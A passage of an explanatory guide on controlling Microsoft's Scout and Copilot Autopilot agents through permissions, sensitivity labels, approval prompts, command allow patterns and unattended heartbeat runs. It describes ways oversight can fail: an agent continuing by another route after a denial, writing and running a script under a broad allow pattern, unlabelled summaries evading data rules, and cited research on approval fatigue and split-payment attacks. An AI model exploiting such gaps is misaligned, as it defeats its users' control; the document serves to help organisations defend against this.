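However, permissions control only which data and functions an account can use, and can't be used to distinguish wanted actions from unwanted ones. The manager's account can send email to anybody, decline any invitation and archive any message, so Scout has permission to decline a meeting with the firm's largest client. Whether the manager wanted that depends on the instruction and the circumstances, which aren't in an access list. Heil similarly argues that an agent may have legitimate access to information without every use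 or disclosure of it being appropriate. The manager can read both the supplier's prices and the customer's emails, but shouldn't include those prices in a reply to the customer.

People with wide permissions usually avoid such mistakes because they know what the information is for and what would happen if it leaked, whereas an agent has to work this out from the text it reads. Approval prompts can catch some of the agent's errors, but they are separate from permissions, so an organisation that relies on permissions alone doesn't have that protection.

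The other weakness is that permissions are often wrong. Someone shares a folder with the whole company to save time, or keeps their old access after moving from human resources to sales. In the invented example, perhaps 300 of the 9,600 files are salary records on a site that somebody opened to all staff by mistake. The manager has never seen them and doesn't know the site exists.

Before agents, such a mistake could go unnoticed for years because nobody went looking. Users can ask Scout to find everything related to a topic, and it will search email, calendars, Teams and documents together. If the manager asks for everything on next year's staffing costs, the salary records are a good match. Scout has stayed within the manager's rights, and the manager has done nothing wrong, but salaries that were hidden in practice are now in a summary and might end up in a slide for the whole team.

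### Oversharing in Microsoft 365

Administrators usually call this oversharing. Redmond (2026) recalls in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* that organisations were unprepared for AI when Microsoft announced Copilot in March 2023. Old files had piled up for years, permissions were "an unmanaged jungle", and security often depended on nobody knowing where things were. Redmond considers the tools for fixing this much better now, but still recommends that companies tighten access to SharePoint and OneDrive files before introducing Copilot.

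Microsoft also treats the problem as current. In slides for a conference in June, the month Scout was released, Microsoft (2026) listed excessive permissions among the risks of AI. In November, Microsoft (2026) wrote in its Entra announcements that agents inherit "unnecessary privileges, persistent access, and weak governance". It quoted a practitioner who said that organisations that don't manage this for people today would struggle with agents. Neither Redmond nor Microsoft estimates how many files a typical company overshares, so a firm can't judge its own exposure from an industry average.

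The firm can, however, estimate how fast the problem grows. Spataro writes that Microsoft 365 gains 10 billion new files every week. Redmond reports that Copilot's 30 million paid users are about 6.75% of all Microsoft 365 users, so there are around 440 million users in total. That is roughly 22 new files per user per week, or 11,000 a week in a firm of 500. Usage varies a lot between firms, but at anything like this rate, a clean-up in June will be out of date by December, so the firm also has to change how people share files by default.

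The remedies Microsoft announced in November address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it can fix | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time access, now also for AI agents | An account that holds powerful rights permanently when it needs them only for one task | Preview |
| Groups that follow the reporting structure | An employee who changes teams and keeps access from the old job | Preview |
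| Rules for the accounts of outside guests | A former contractor who can still open a project site | Generally available |

Just-in-time access suits agents with their own accounts, because an administrator can give those accounts very few permanent rights. It helps less with the Scout preview, which mostly reaches ordinary files that the employee can open every day. None of the three would find the salary records in the example, because their owner shared them with all staff and everyone in the "all staff" group belongs there. Someone has to look for widely shared files and ask the owners whether they meant to share them so widely. In the example, removing the manager's access to that one site would reduce the number of files Scout can reach from 9,600 to 9,300.

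Before a pilot with 20 people, the firm can check what those 20 accounts can open, starting with sites open to the whole company. It doesn't have to clean up everything first. As a quick first step, each pilot user can search Microsoft 365 for words such as "salary", "dismissal" and "acquisition" before installing Scout. Scout could also find anything surprising that these searches turn up.

### How sensitivity labels restrict Scout

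Sensitivity labels can limit where information goes after Scout has read it. According to Microsoft's guide, the Scout preview tracks the labels on everything it opens during a session. When it reads an email or file marked "Confidential", the sensitivity level of the whole session rises, and the app shows the user the new level.

Suppose the manager asks Scout to read a confidential supplier contract and post the main points in the project's Teams channel. Reading the contract raises the session's level. Microsoft says that Scout doesn't write labelled content to unprotected destinations, such as Teams channels, plain text files and external tools. Scout should therefore decline to post the summary. If the manager then asks it to share the contract with a colleague, Scout reminds the manager of the session's level and asks for confirmation.

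Tracking the whole session makes sense because a language model mixes its sources. Once Scout has read the contract, a price from it could appear in a paragraph about something else, and individual sentences don't carry labels. But one confidential file can interfere with unrelated work. Microsoft says the level rises but not how it comes down, so users will probably do best to handle confidential material in a separate conversation.

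Microsoft doesn't explain whether a fixed check in the software blocks the forbidden destinations or whether the language model is only instructed to avoid them. A fixed check would be much more dependable, since models sometimes fail to follow instructions. Scout also saves information it identifies as important in a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. Each memory records its origin, such as an earlier session or an external source, but Microsoft doesn't mention a sensitivity level. If Scout remembers the contract price, it might use that price a week later in a session where it has opened nothing confidential. Users can review and delete these memories in the settings, and it would be sensible to do so after working on a confidential matter.

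The mechanism also works only if someone has labelled the file. If the salary records have no label, reading them doesn't raise the session's level, and nothing in this system stops Scout from posting them in a Teams channel. People probably forget to label the same files they share carelessly, so labels may help least with files that are already shared too widely.

### The promise about data protection and the warning in the documentation

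Microsoft promised in June that Scout would enforce an organisation's data rules before sending or writing anything. According to the company's launch post, this covers data loss prevention as well as labels. Data loss prevention rules look for sensitive material and block an action or warn the user. A rule might stop an email to an outside address if the attachment has a "Confidential" label or contains credit card numbers.

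Microsoft is more cautious in its answers on responsible use. It says Scout can recognise and display labels, but that content Scout generates or modifies "may not automatically inherit or enforce those labels in all scenarios". Users should apply the right label themselves before they store or share such content. Requests sent through GitHub Copilot are an exception to the promise because label enforcement doesn't cover them.

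Both statements can be true of documents. A rule that checks for a "Confidential" label before an email goes out can work as designed and still let through a document that should have the label but doesn't. Suppose the manager asks Scout to summarise the confidential contract in a new Word file. The summary contains the prices and the termination date, but it has no label. A week later, the manager attaches it to an email to another supplier. By then, the session that read the contract has ended, and the rule doesn't apply because the summary has no label.

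Rules that examine the content itself are more useful here. A rule that detects credit card numbers works as well on a new document as on the original. But such rules are hard to write for a negotiating position or a reason for a dismissal, which can be worded in many ways. For material like that, the organisation depends on the user remembering to add the label, and the user may not know that the summary lacks one.

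It is less clear which controls apply to Copilot Autopilot. Heil reports that Purview supports labels, data loss prevention and several other controls for agents in Agent 365. Purview's documentation doesn't list encryption without a sensitivity label as supported, so its controls may not work on files that a firm encrypts in some other way. Coverage also differs by agent and type of interaction, and Heil advises organisations to check which controls apply to their agents.

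A firm can do that check in an hour with a made-up contract. An administrator labels it "Confidential", asks the agent to summarise it in a new document, and checks whether the summary has the label. In a new conversation, the administrator asks the agent to email the summary to a test address outside the firm. If the email arrives, the firm should keep the agent away from confidential files until it has a rule that blocks such emails. Reminding the 20 pilot users to label their documents is also worthwhile, but it won't help with a summary that an agent writes and sends while its user is asleep.

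## Setting which actions need approval

An access list can't show whether the Dublin manager wants to decline a client's meeting, so somebody has to ask. The Scout preview does this with approval prompts. While the user is at the keyboard, Scout carries out an action without asking, pauses for an answer, or refuses. Users can change many of these settings, sometimes with one click during a task.

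### Auto-approve, prompt and deny

Microsoft illustrates the three outcomes mainly with shell commands, which are typed instructions that run programs on a computer.

| Outcome | What Scout does | Examples from Microsoft | What the examples do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve | Runs the command without asking | `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `git log` | List files, show a file's contents, search text, show a project's history |
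| Prompt | Pauses until the user approves or denies | `npm install`, `git push`, `curl`, any file write | Install software, upload code, transfer data over a network, change a file |
| Deny | Blocks the command | `rm -rf /`, `format` | Delete everything on a disk, erase a drive |

In Microsoft 365, Microsoft requires Scout to get confirmation before it replies to a message or sends, shares, forwards or updates information that other people can see. Sending a Teams message needs confirmation, and so does declining a meeting, because the organiser sees the response. Scout can save a draft in the manager's mailbox without confirmation.

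This rule doesn't clearly cover changes that only the user would notice. One of Microsoft's sample requests is to move all newsletters to the archive folder. If Scout archives an invoice by mistake, nobody else sees the change, but the user may miss a payment. It is also unclear when writing a file needs approval. Microsoft's overview lists writing files among the actions that users approve, but its answers on responsible use exempt files that match an auto-approved pattern. Users can test a particular kind of change on something unimportant to see whether a prompt appears.

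Scout also pauses when it needs more information, and offers a set of choices and a "Skip" button. If the user skips, Scout continues the task with the information it already has.

"Deny" blocks only the action in the prompt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examined how software practitioners make permission decisions about AI agents. One interviewee refused several requests, then watched the agent continue with another approach and didn't know whether it still respected the limit. Scout often has more than one way to do a task too. For example, it can reach a website through the browser or a command. A user who objects to the goal itself should deny the action and tell Scout to drop the task.

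### Does Scout ask before it reads?

Microsoft's documentation seems inconsistent about whether every action needs approval. Its installation guide lists auto-approve as off by default and states, "All actions require user confirmation." But its guide to using Scout lists `ls`, `cat` and similar commands as running without a prompt.

The likely explanation is a switch named "Auto-approve read-only". In *Microsoft Scout*, a series of hands-on guides to the June version, Sutheesh (2026) shows a settings page with the status line "Read-only operations auto-approved" and says this was a deliberate change from the default. If so, Microsoft's list shows which commands count as read-only, and those commands skip the prompt only after the user turns the switch on. But Sutheesh cites Microsoft's documentation for the default and didn't check it on a fresh installation, so the question isn't fully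 settled.

"All actions" probably doesn't include reading email, either. Scout would be almost unusable for summarising 30 unread messages if it needed approval to open each one, and elsewhere Microsoft asks for approval only for sensitive actions. New users can check both points in a minute by looking at the status line under Permissions in the settings, asking Scout to run `ls` in its workspace folder, and then asking it to summarise one email.

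The default matters because reading can also cause harm. The `cat` command can display a file of passwords, and Scout may then send the text to an AI model outside Microsoft 365. Auto-approving reads is reasonable in a workspace that contains only ordinary project documents, but it is riskier for a developer who keeps passwords in a settings file.

### Tool groups, sensitive paths and command patterns

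Switching off a whole group of tools, such as the browser or Work IQ, is the strongest control a user has. According to Microsoft, the tools in a disabled group don't appear in the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the language model. Scout therefore can't request them, and the user can't approve them by mistake.

Turning off the Work IQ switch probably doesn't stop Scout from sending email, because Scout handles individual emails and calendar entries through a separate set of tools. A user who wants to be sure Scout can't send email can leave Microsoft 365 unconnected.

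Sensitive paths are files or folders that Scout may not read or change without explicit approval, even if those actions are otherwise automatic. The manager could auto-approve reading in general and mark the "Contracts" folder as sensitive. Microsoft doesn't explain whether this protection also applies when Scout runs a script that opens a sensitive file, so it would be safer to keep passwords and similar secrets out of Scout's workspace.

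Users can also write patterns for shell commands. Scout runs a command without asking if it matches an allow pattern, and always blocks a command that matches a deny pattern. Blocking a command doesn't necessarily prevent the action it performs, because many commands can achieve the same result. If a user blocks `curl`, for example, other programs can still transfer data over the network.

These settings determine how often a user sees an approval prompt. When Sutheesh asked Scout for an interactive dashboard, Scout built it and saved the file in the workspace without an approval prompt because the existing settings allowed this. Sending an email or running a shell command would still have required approval.

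### A reply to a colleague

Sarah, who works in Seattle, emails the Dublin manager to ask when Thursday's budget review starts. The manager tells Scout, "Reply to Sarah's email and confirm the meeting time."

1. Scout finds Sarah's email and looks up the meeting in the manager's calendar.
2. It drafts a reply saying that the review starts on Thursday at 5 p.m.
3. Because sending an email needs confirmation, Scout pauses and shows the manager a preview.
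4. The manager checks the recipient and the text, and notices that the draft gives no time zone. Sarah could take 5 p.m. to mean Seattle time, which is eight hours behind Dublin. The manager chooses "Deny" and asks Scout to give both times.
5. Scout shows a new draft with "5 p.m. in Dublin, 9 a.m. in Seattle". The manager chooses "Approve", which allows this one email.

Checking the preview might take 15 seconds, and it catches an error that no access rule or sensitivity label would detect. But it only helps with mistakes the manager can recognise. If the calendar contains two budget reviews and Scout picks the wrong one, the email will look normal.

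At the last step, the manager could also choose "Always allow", but Microsoft doesn't explain which emails this would cover. It could be replies to Sarah, all replies or all email. If it covers all email, Scout could write to clients without showing the manager a preview. "Approve" is the better choice for any message to another person, unless the prompt states exactly what "Always allow" would cover.

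This does appear in at least one kind of prompt. Sutheesh shows the card that appeared when Scout tried to save a diagram in the Downloads folder, outside its workspace. The card included a warning that "Always allow" would give Scout write access to everything in that folder. Choosing it would have let Scout overwrite any download, although the user only wanted to save one file.

The buttons on this card, "Allow", "Allow for session", "Allow everywhere" and "Deny", also differ from the three that Microsoft describes. "Allow for session" lasts until Scout restarts, so a user doing an afternoon of similar work can avoid repeated prompts without granting a permanent permission.

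### An allow pattern that goes too far

A finance analyst in the same firm has a small program, `report.py`, that adds up the week's figures from a spreadsheet. Scout runs it every Monday with the command `python report.py`, and every Monday the analyst approves the command. After a month, the analyst adds the allow pattern `python *.py`, which is one of Microsoft's own examples. The asterisk stands for any text, so the pattern now covers much more than the weekly report:

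| Command | What the program does in this example | Did the analyst mean to allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| `python report.py` | Adds up the week's figures | Yes |
| `python cleanup.py` | Deletes files more than 30 days old | No, the analyst had forgotten about it |
| `python upload.py` | Copies the figures to a website | No, Scout wrote it a minute ago |

The pattern also weakens the other two outcomes. Scout normally pauses before it uses `curl` and blocks `rm -rf /`, but a Python program can transfer data without `curl` and delete files without `rm`. In its documentation for Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, GitHub warns that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do, including deleting files and making network requests.

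Scout might need approval to create `upload.py`. The analyst would then see a request to save a file, and might approve it without realising that Scout can run the file without asking again. If the analyst has also auto-approved file writes, Scout can write and run the program without prompting.

The exact pattern `python report.py` would exclude the other two programs. But it specifies only the program's name, not its contents, so if Scout edits `report.py`, the new version can also run without a prompt. Microsoft's other example, `npm test`, has the same problem, since it runs whatever test command the project's configuration file contains. The analyst should therefore use the exact name and keep approval on for changes to the program.

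Approving each command doesn't fully solve this either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises any code in the file. Scout shows the exact command before running it, but the analyst still has to know what the program does.

### The case for and against prompts

An approval prompt lets someone who knows the circumstances stop an action before it affects other people. This is valuable for email, because the sender can rarely take a message back once somebody has read it. The burden is small if there are only a few prompts a day. Microsoft also depends on this review, since it tells users to treat Scout's messages, documents and code as drafts and check them before sharing.

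However, a prompt only protects people who read it. If Scout shows the manager 40 prompts in a day, reading each one for 15 seconds takes ten minutes. Clicking "Approve" after two seconds takes 80 seconds in total, and most days nothing bad will happen. The manager therefore has a reason to stop reading, and the firm may still believe that a person checks every action.

Some users can't judge what they are approving, however carefully they read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents present their requests and concludes that technical users can assess the raw text of a command but other people typically can't. Some products add an explanation of the risk. Scout's preview of an email should work well for almost anyone, but the exact text of a shell command means little to most project managers.

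*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds that relying on users for approval creates a high risk of fatigue, which makes people more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access. But the only alternative these products offer is often a second AI model that reviews the actions, and users may have little or no control over that model.

### How carefully do people review?

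The clearest measurements come from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people's reviews of code from AI agents changed over time. Among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. Among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, another coding agent, it rose by 3.8 points. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more and 35% approved less.

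A higher approval rate could reflect better agents, reviewers who had learned when to trust them, or habit. After also analysing how much effort reviewers put into their comments, the researchers concluded that habit explained the pattern better than well-founded trust alone. They suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look when somebody approves a long series of changes in a row.

The pattern is probably similar in office work, but the numbers may differ. Code reviewers look at a finished set of changes, and a team can usually reverse bad changes. Scout's users see one short request in the middle of other work, so they may be even more tempted to approve it without checking. But an email to a colleague is much easier to judge than several hundred lines of code, and the sender will be embarrassed if it is wrong.

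*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompts gave users too little information (a report could involve both). Some users had turned off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. These figures don't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, since people rarely report sessions that go well. A project manager will also see far fewer prompts than a programmer, so should feel less pressure to turn them off.

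*Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than a real preference. This is a good reason to be wary of "Always allow", since a user who has approved the same action ten times may have done so because they were busy, not because they trust it.

None of these studies measures how often office workers approve a request without reading it, and Microsoft hasn't published such figures for Scout. A firm can get a rough idea during its pilot. If a user has approved 200 prompts and refused none, either Scout is doing very well or the user has stopped reading. The user can reread 20 of the emails Scout sent and count how many they would have changed. Two or three wrong dates or names would suggest that they had stopped reading the prompts.

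### Fewer prompts, about the right things

The usual response to approval fatigue is to prompt only for actions that matter. One method is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can work without affecting anything else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic, which cut prompts in its coding agent by 84% by automatically approving actions inside a sandbox. This works for files and commands if the sandbox has the right settings, but it can't do much for email, because a message has to leave the sandbox to be useful.

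*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes that reducing prompts helps only if the remaining ones are about the right actions. The researchers simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each prompt made the user more likely to approve the next one. When the agent asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Actions that the rules allowed without a prompt accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The researchers assumed how quickly users tire of prompts, so these numbers aren't estimates of real behaviour.

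In one of their scenarios, the attacker split a large payment into small pieces. This always worked unless the rules limited the total, which stopped it every time. An office could make the same mistake by requiring approval only for emails to more than ten people, since Scout could send ten separate emails without a prompt.

Whether an action needs approval should depend mostly on who it affects and whether the user can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people without a professional software background, who are closer to most of Scout's users. They write plain-language rules based on the consequences of an action, and the agent can still ask them when it runs. But Scout's patterns depend on the wording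 of a command, so users have to think through the consequences themselves.

The Dublin manager could choose settings like these:

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search project files | Auto-approve, with "Contracts" as a sensitive path | It happens often and changes nothing |
| Create or edit files in the workspace | Auto-approve, if the folder keeps earlier versions | The manager can restore the old version |
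| Run shell commands | Turn the group off | The manager has no need for it |
| Send email, post in Teams or answer invitations | Approve each one | Other people see the result at once |

If 25 of the manager's 40 daily prompts were about reading files and seven were about editing them, the manager would have eight left without those, all about something another person will see. Reading the eight for 15 seconds each would take two minutes a day.

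Administrators can override such choices. Sutheesh describes a policy, ForcePrompt, that stops Scout from auto-approving anything, and recommends it for regulated organisations but warns that it slows work considerably. ForcePrompt guarantees that a prompt appears, but it would also bring back all 40 prompts, and the manager might then read the eight important ones less carefully. Another policy, RestrictToWorkspace, looks more useful for most office workers. It keeps Scout out of files beyond the workspace folder without adding prompts for routine work inside it.

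### What is known about approvals in Copilot Autopilot

Microsoft has published much less about approvals in Copilot Autopilot. Its November description doesn't mention a list of commands, patterns or an equivalent of "Always allow". The best evidence comes from Microsoft's demonstrations.

In the expenses demonstration, the agent fills in the whole form and asks the user before submitting it. This is a sensible place for a prompt because the user can review and correct the complete report before anyone else acts on it. If the agent asked about each of 15 receipts separately, the user might well stop reading after the first few. But a single prompt for 15 entries is also easy to skim, so the user should at least compare the total with the receipts.

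Microsoft also describes an agent that flags decisions for its user, such as one about a supplier's purchase order with a deadline, and lists the possible actions. Choosing between them takes the user more thought than clicking "Approve" on an action the agent has already chosen.

When users set up an Autopilot, they approve a plan before it starts. Other agents, including Devin, also ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. This reduces the number of prompts, but users have to judge actions that the agent hasn't worked out yet. For example, Microsoft suggests a routine that sends a daily status email about a product launch. A user may approve that plan on Monday, when the launch is going well, without knowing what Thursday's email will say about a delay. Microsoft doesn't explain whether the agent would check with the user again before sending it. A cautious user could include in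 the goal an instruction to show each draft first, but the agent may not always follow it.

The 40 Teams replies in the Ignite demonstration went into a review queue. rquickenden reports that the agent had sorted them by priority and that the user could edit them. Editing is better than only being able to approve or deny, because the user can correct one sentence without asking for a new draft. Reviewing 40 drafts at 30 seconds each still takes 20 minutes, so many users will probably read the first few closely and skim the rest. Users should also ask their administrator whether the organisation approves Autopilot's actions automatically, because if it does, they may wait for a prompt that never appears.

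## Letting Scout work while the user is away

When the user is away, nobody can answer an approval prompt, so by default the Scout preview's heartbeat mode skips any action that needs approval. Copilot Autopilot is meant to work alone for days or weeks and may continue without confirming each step.

### Heartbeat mode

In the preview's heartbeat mode, Scout runs one standing instruction at a fixed interval without waiting for a message. The user writes the instruction in the app's Heartbeat panel, chooses an interval of 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour or two hours, and sets the days and hours when heartbeat is active. Microsoft suggests using the mode to sort an inbox or check a calendar for clashes.

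For someone who works from 9:00 to 18:00, the interval strongly affects the number of runs. The last column assumes 20 users and 21 working days.

| Interval | Runs per day | Longest wait before Scout sees a new message during working hours | Runs per month for 20 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 36 | 15 minutes | 15,120 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 30 minutes | 7,560 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 hour | 3,780 |
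| 2 hours | 5 | 2 hours | 2,100 |

Every run uses the language model and adds to the GitHub bill, even if nothing has happened since the last one. The shortest interval makes sense only for things that go out of date quickly, such as a request to move a meeting this afternoon. If a purchase decision has been stuck for a week, a delay of an hour or two hardly matters.

The computer has to stay on while the user is away. Heartbeat presumably stops when a laptop goes to sleep. Microsoft says that if Scout loses its connection, work in progress pauses and resumes later, but it isn't clear whether Scout also makes up the runs it missed.

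### Automations

An automation is a separate saved task with its own instruction and trigger. A schedule trigger starts it at a set time, such as every Monday at 9:00. A condition trigger starts it when something becomes true, and the user specifies what Scout checks and how often. Automations can have several steps. The "One-shot" setting makes an automation run once and then turn off. Users can also import automations from GitHub, but should read the instructions in them first.

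Heartbeat suits work where the user can't say in advance what will need attention, while an automation is better when the user knows what time or event should trigger the work. If the Dublin manager wants a project summary on Monday mornings, a scheduled automation would run once a week. On a 15-minute heartbeat, Scout would have to check 180 times a week whether the summary was due.

A condition trigger needs more care because the condition can stay true. Suppose the manager creates an automation that drafts a reminder if the finance director hasn't answered a request by Thursday noon. The director may still not have answered an hour later. Microsoft writes that such an automation runs when something "becomes true", which suggests a single run, but turning on "One-shot" ensures it. The instruction should ask for a draft. If it asked Scout to send the reminder, Scout might skip that step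 for lack of approval, and the automation could then turn itself off without producing a reminder.

### The rules for absence

Heartbeat has its own permission policy, separate from the one for conversations. Microsoft gives three defaults:

| Situation | In a conversation | In heartbeat mode |
|---|---|---|
| An action needs approval | Scout pauses and asks | Scout skips the action |
| A calendar event is tentative | Scout asks before offering that time | Scout treats the time as busy |
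| Scout writes to somebody | The user sees the message first | The message has only generic content, never private data |

These rules apply to every heartbeat run. Most runs will happen during office hours, when the user may well be at the computer, but Scout still skips the action. The user can ask for it again in an ordinary conversation and approve it there.

There is no sign that Scout saves skipped actions for later. The Heartbeat panel logs what each run did, but Microsoft doesn't mention a list of what Scout skipped, so it would be wise to end the standing instruction with a request for one.

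The rule about generic content probably matters only after a user has changed the policy so that heartbeat can send messages. Sending an email normally needs approval, so heartbeat should skip it. "Could you give me an update on the purchase request?" would presumably count as generic, while a message that includes the price would not. A message that names the supplier is harder to classify. The language model probably has to classify each message, and it will sometimes make mistakes.

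Automations also have a stricter policy than conversations, but Microsoft lists these three defaults only for heartbeat. The form for creating an automation has no field for permissions. A user who depends on one of these rules in an automation should test the rule first, for instance by having the automation send an email to their second address.

### One day and 36 runs

The following day is invented, but Scout behaves in it as the defaults say it should. It is a Tuesday in July, and the Dublin manager has set heartbeat to run every 15 minutes from 9:00 to 18:00. The standing instruction tells Scout to:

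- find an hour between Wednesday and Friday for a call with Sarah in Seattle and Wei in Singapore
- look for purchase requests that have gone five working days without an answer
- block time for work that is due this week
- draft any messages that are needed, and list whatever it had to skip

Seattle is eight hours behind Dublin and Singapore is seven hours ahead, so no hour falls within everybody's working day. Sarah has offered to start at 7:00 and Wei to stay up until 23:00, so the call can only take place between 15:00 and 16:00 Dublin time each day.

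The purchase is a €12,000 software order. At 10:20 the previous Tuesday, the manager asked the finance director to approve it and has heard nothing since. The supplier's offer expires on Friday.

| Run | Reads | Does | Skips | Leaves for the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | All three calendars: Wei is busy on Wednesday, and the manager has a tentative event on Thursday | Picks Friday, blocks the hour in the manager's own calendar and drafts an email proposing it | Inviting Sarah and Wei | Checking the time and sending the email |
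| 10:30 | The purchase request, now five working days old, and the supplier's offer | Reports the delay and drafts a reminder | Sending the reminder | Deciding whether to chase the director |
| 13:45 | An email from the manager's boss, who wants a report by Thursday | Blocks two hours on Wednesday morning | Telling the boss that Thursday is fine | Writing the report |
| 15:00 | A question from the finance director: is the price still €12,000? | Finds the price in the offer and drafts an answer | Sending the answer | Confirming the price |
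| 17:15 | A reply from Sarah, who can't do Friday but is free on Thursday | Checks Thursday again and still counts it as busy | Proposing a new time to Wei | Deciding whether the tentative event matters |

The manager opened the Heartbeat panel at 12:30, read both drafts and sent them, which is why the finance director and Sarah replied in the afternoon. Scout found something to do in five of the 36 runs and nothing new that mattered in the other 31.

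The draft email about the call was ready at 9:00, when it was 16:00 in Singapore and Wei was still at work. By 12:30 Wei had gone home, so the manager won't get an answer until Wednesday, most of a day later than if the email had gone out at 9:00.

Treating the tentative event as busy also had a drawback. In a conversation, Scout would have asked about Thursday, and the manager would have said that the event was unlikely to happen. Sarah could have made Thursday, but she received a proposal that didn't suit her, and Wei received one for 22:00 on a Friday. The default is still reasonable, because double-booking three people is worse than losing a possible slot. The user can avoid the problem by confirming or deleting tentative events before relying on heartbeat.

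Scout's active hours also matter when colleagues work in other time zones. Sarah starts work at 17:00 Dublin time, so only the last four runs of the day can pick up her replies. If she had written at 18:05, Scout wouldn't have read her message until 9:00 the next morning. Extending the active hours to 20:00 would add eight runs and cover most of the Seattle morning, as long as the manager leaves the laptop on.

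At 9:15, Scout gets the same calendars and instruction as it did at 9:00, so it may write a second draft if it doesn't find the first. Scout saves memories and can search its past sessions, so it may well find the earlier draft, but Microsoft doesn't describe how information passes from one heartbeat run to the next. The manager should add a line to the instruction telling Scout to look for an existing draft or calendar block before making a new one, and should count the drafts at the end of the first morning.

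### How proactive is the scheduling?

In the preview, Scout can prepare a meeting on its own, but it normally needs confirmation before sending an invitation, because the invitation goes to other people. Without being asked that morning, Scout compared three calendars, found the only workable hour and wrote the email, but the meeting still wasn't booked at 18:00. Microsoft's launch post says that Scout "can proactively schedule and coordinate meeting times across time zones", which could easily lead a reader to expect Scout to book the call while they were away.

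The post also says that Scout keeps the user in the loop and that sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off". The claim and the default are compatible if "schedule" means getting everything ready, but not if it means adding the meeting to everybody's calendar.

According to the post, Scout also "automatically blocks time" for upcoming work. This is more plausible for an unattended agent, because a block in the manager's own calendar sends nothing to anyone. But Scout needs confirmation before it updates information that other people can see, and colleagues who check the manager's availability will see that Wednesday morning is taken. If that rule is applied strictly, heartbeat would skip the block too. The user can find out on the first day by asking for a block and checking whether it appears.

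Automatic blocks can also cause small problems. If Scout reserves two hours for every deadline, the manager soon looks busy all week, and colleagues who want a meeting have to ask. A limit in the instruction, such as four hours of blocks a week, would help.

The claim that Scout can spot the stalled decision is the most credible, because Scout only has to read and report. However, the manager learned about the delay at 12:30, two hours after Scout did, because the report was in a log that nobody was looking at. Microsoft describes the log but doesn't mention an alert. If calendar blocks work, the manager could have Scout add a short one called "Purchase decision overdue", and Outlook's ordinary reminders would alert the manager.

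### Loosening the policy

Users can change heartbeat's permissions from the Heartbeat panel. Suppose the manager had allowed heartbeat to send emails and invitations before that Tuesday began.

The proposal for the call now goes out at 9:00, so Wei can answer before leaving work. The finance director gets a reminder at 10:30 instead of 12:30. Sending messages earlier helps, particularly in a team spread over 15 time zones, where a message that arrives after someone has left work waits until the next day. Most messages of this kind are also harmless. Few people mind a polite question about an overdue request, and the rule about generic content should keep prices and personal details out of it.

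But Scout proposes Friday, which is the wrong day. With the default policy, the manager had a chance to notice this before sending. Now Sarah and Wei get the proposal before the manager sees it, and someone has to apologise and start again. The reminder could also go wrong. If the director rang at 10:00 to ask for one more day, Scout would have no record of the call, and half an hour later the director would get an email from the manager's address asking where the approval is.

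Repetition is more serious when Scout can send messages. If Scout fails to notice its own earlier reminder, a restricted heartbeat fills the drafts folder, which is annoying. With permission to send, Scout could send the finance director the same reminder 18 times between 10:30 and 14:45.

The new permission doesn't help at 15:00, because the director wants to know the price and a generic message can't include it. The manager could also relax the rule that messages must be generic, but that rule is the one to keep. Without it, Scout could send confidential details to the wrong person while nobody is watching, and a later correction wouldn't undo that.

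The manager can get most of the benefit without changing anything. If the manager checks the Heartbeat panel at 9:05, which takes a minute or two, the email reaches Wei almost as early as it would if Scout had sent it alone. A second check after lunch would catch the purchase, and a third at 17:20 would catch Sarah's reply. Reading every message before it goes out therefore takes only three short checks a day.

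Loosening the policy makes more sense for someone who can't do this, such as a person who spends whole days in workshops. It would be best to start with one kind of action whose mistakes are easy to repair, and to use a longer interval so that any fault repeats less often. At two-hour intervals, the same fault would have produced two reminders instead of 18 by 14:45. Microsoft says that users can customise the policy but doesn't list the options, so the panel may not allow permissions as narrow as "invitations to these two colleagues".

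### Goals and routines in Copilot Autopilot

Heartbeat repeats an instruction, while Copilot Autopilot works out the steps toward a goal the user gives it. The examples in Microsoft's November description include keeping a procurement process on track and staying ahead of commitments. Autopilot users can also set up routines, such as a daily status email, which are more like the preview's scheduled automations.

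The agent can work towards a goal for weeks, and the work can change along the way. It watches Teams channels for updates, tracks what people have promised and follows up on conversations. TecStudio's *Microsoft Copilot Autopilot executa tarefas mesmo com o notebook desligado* (2026) describes a supplier review in which the agent draws up the timetable and work plan, prepares the meetings and asks the people involved for information. The Dublin manager would otherwise do most of this work.

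During setup, the user chooses from suggested goals and then approves the agent's plan. This approval matters because the user may see few prompts afterwards. TecStudio, drawing on the news site Windows Latest, reports that users are shown a notice during setup that Autopilot may act without asking for confirmation at each step. Microsoft also says that the agent can check with the user before important actions. If both are true, how often the agent asks depends on which actions count as important. Microsoft's demonstration suggests that submitting an expenses form counts, but sending the finance director a reminder may not, since asking colleagues for updates is one of Autopilot's intended uses.

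That would reverse the preview's default, since Heartbeat drafts the reminder and waits, whereas Autopilot might send it. According to TecStudio, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described Copilot in 2023 as a copilot and not an autopilot. The article suggests that being in control may now mean supervising the agent rather than approving every click. That describes the change fairly, but supervision only works if the user finds out what the agent is doing in time to step in.

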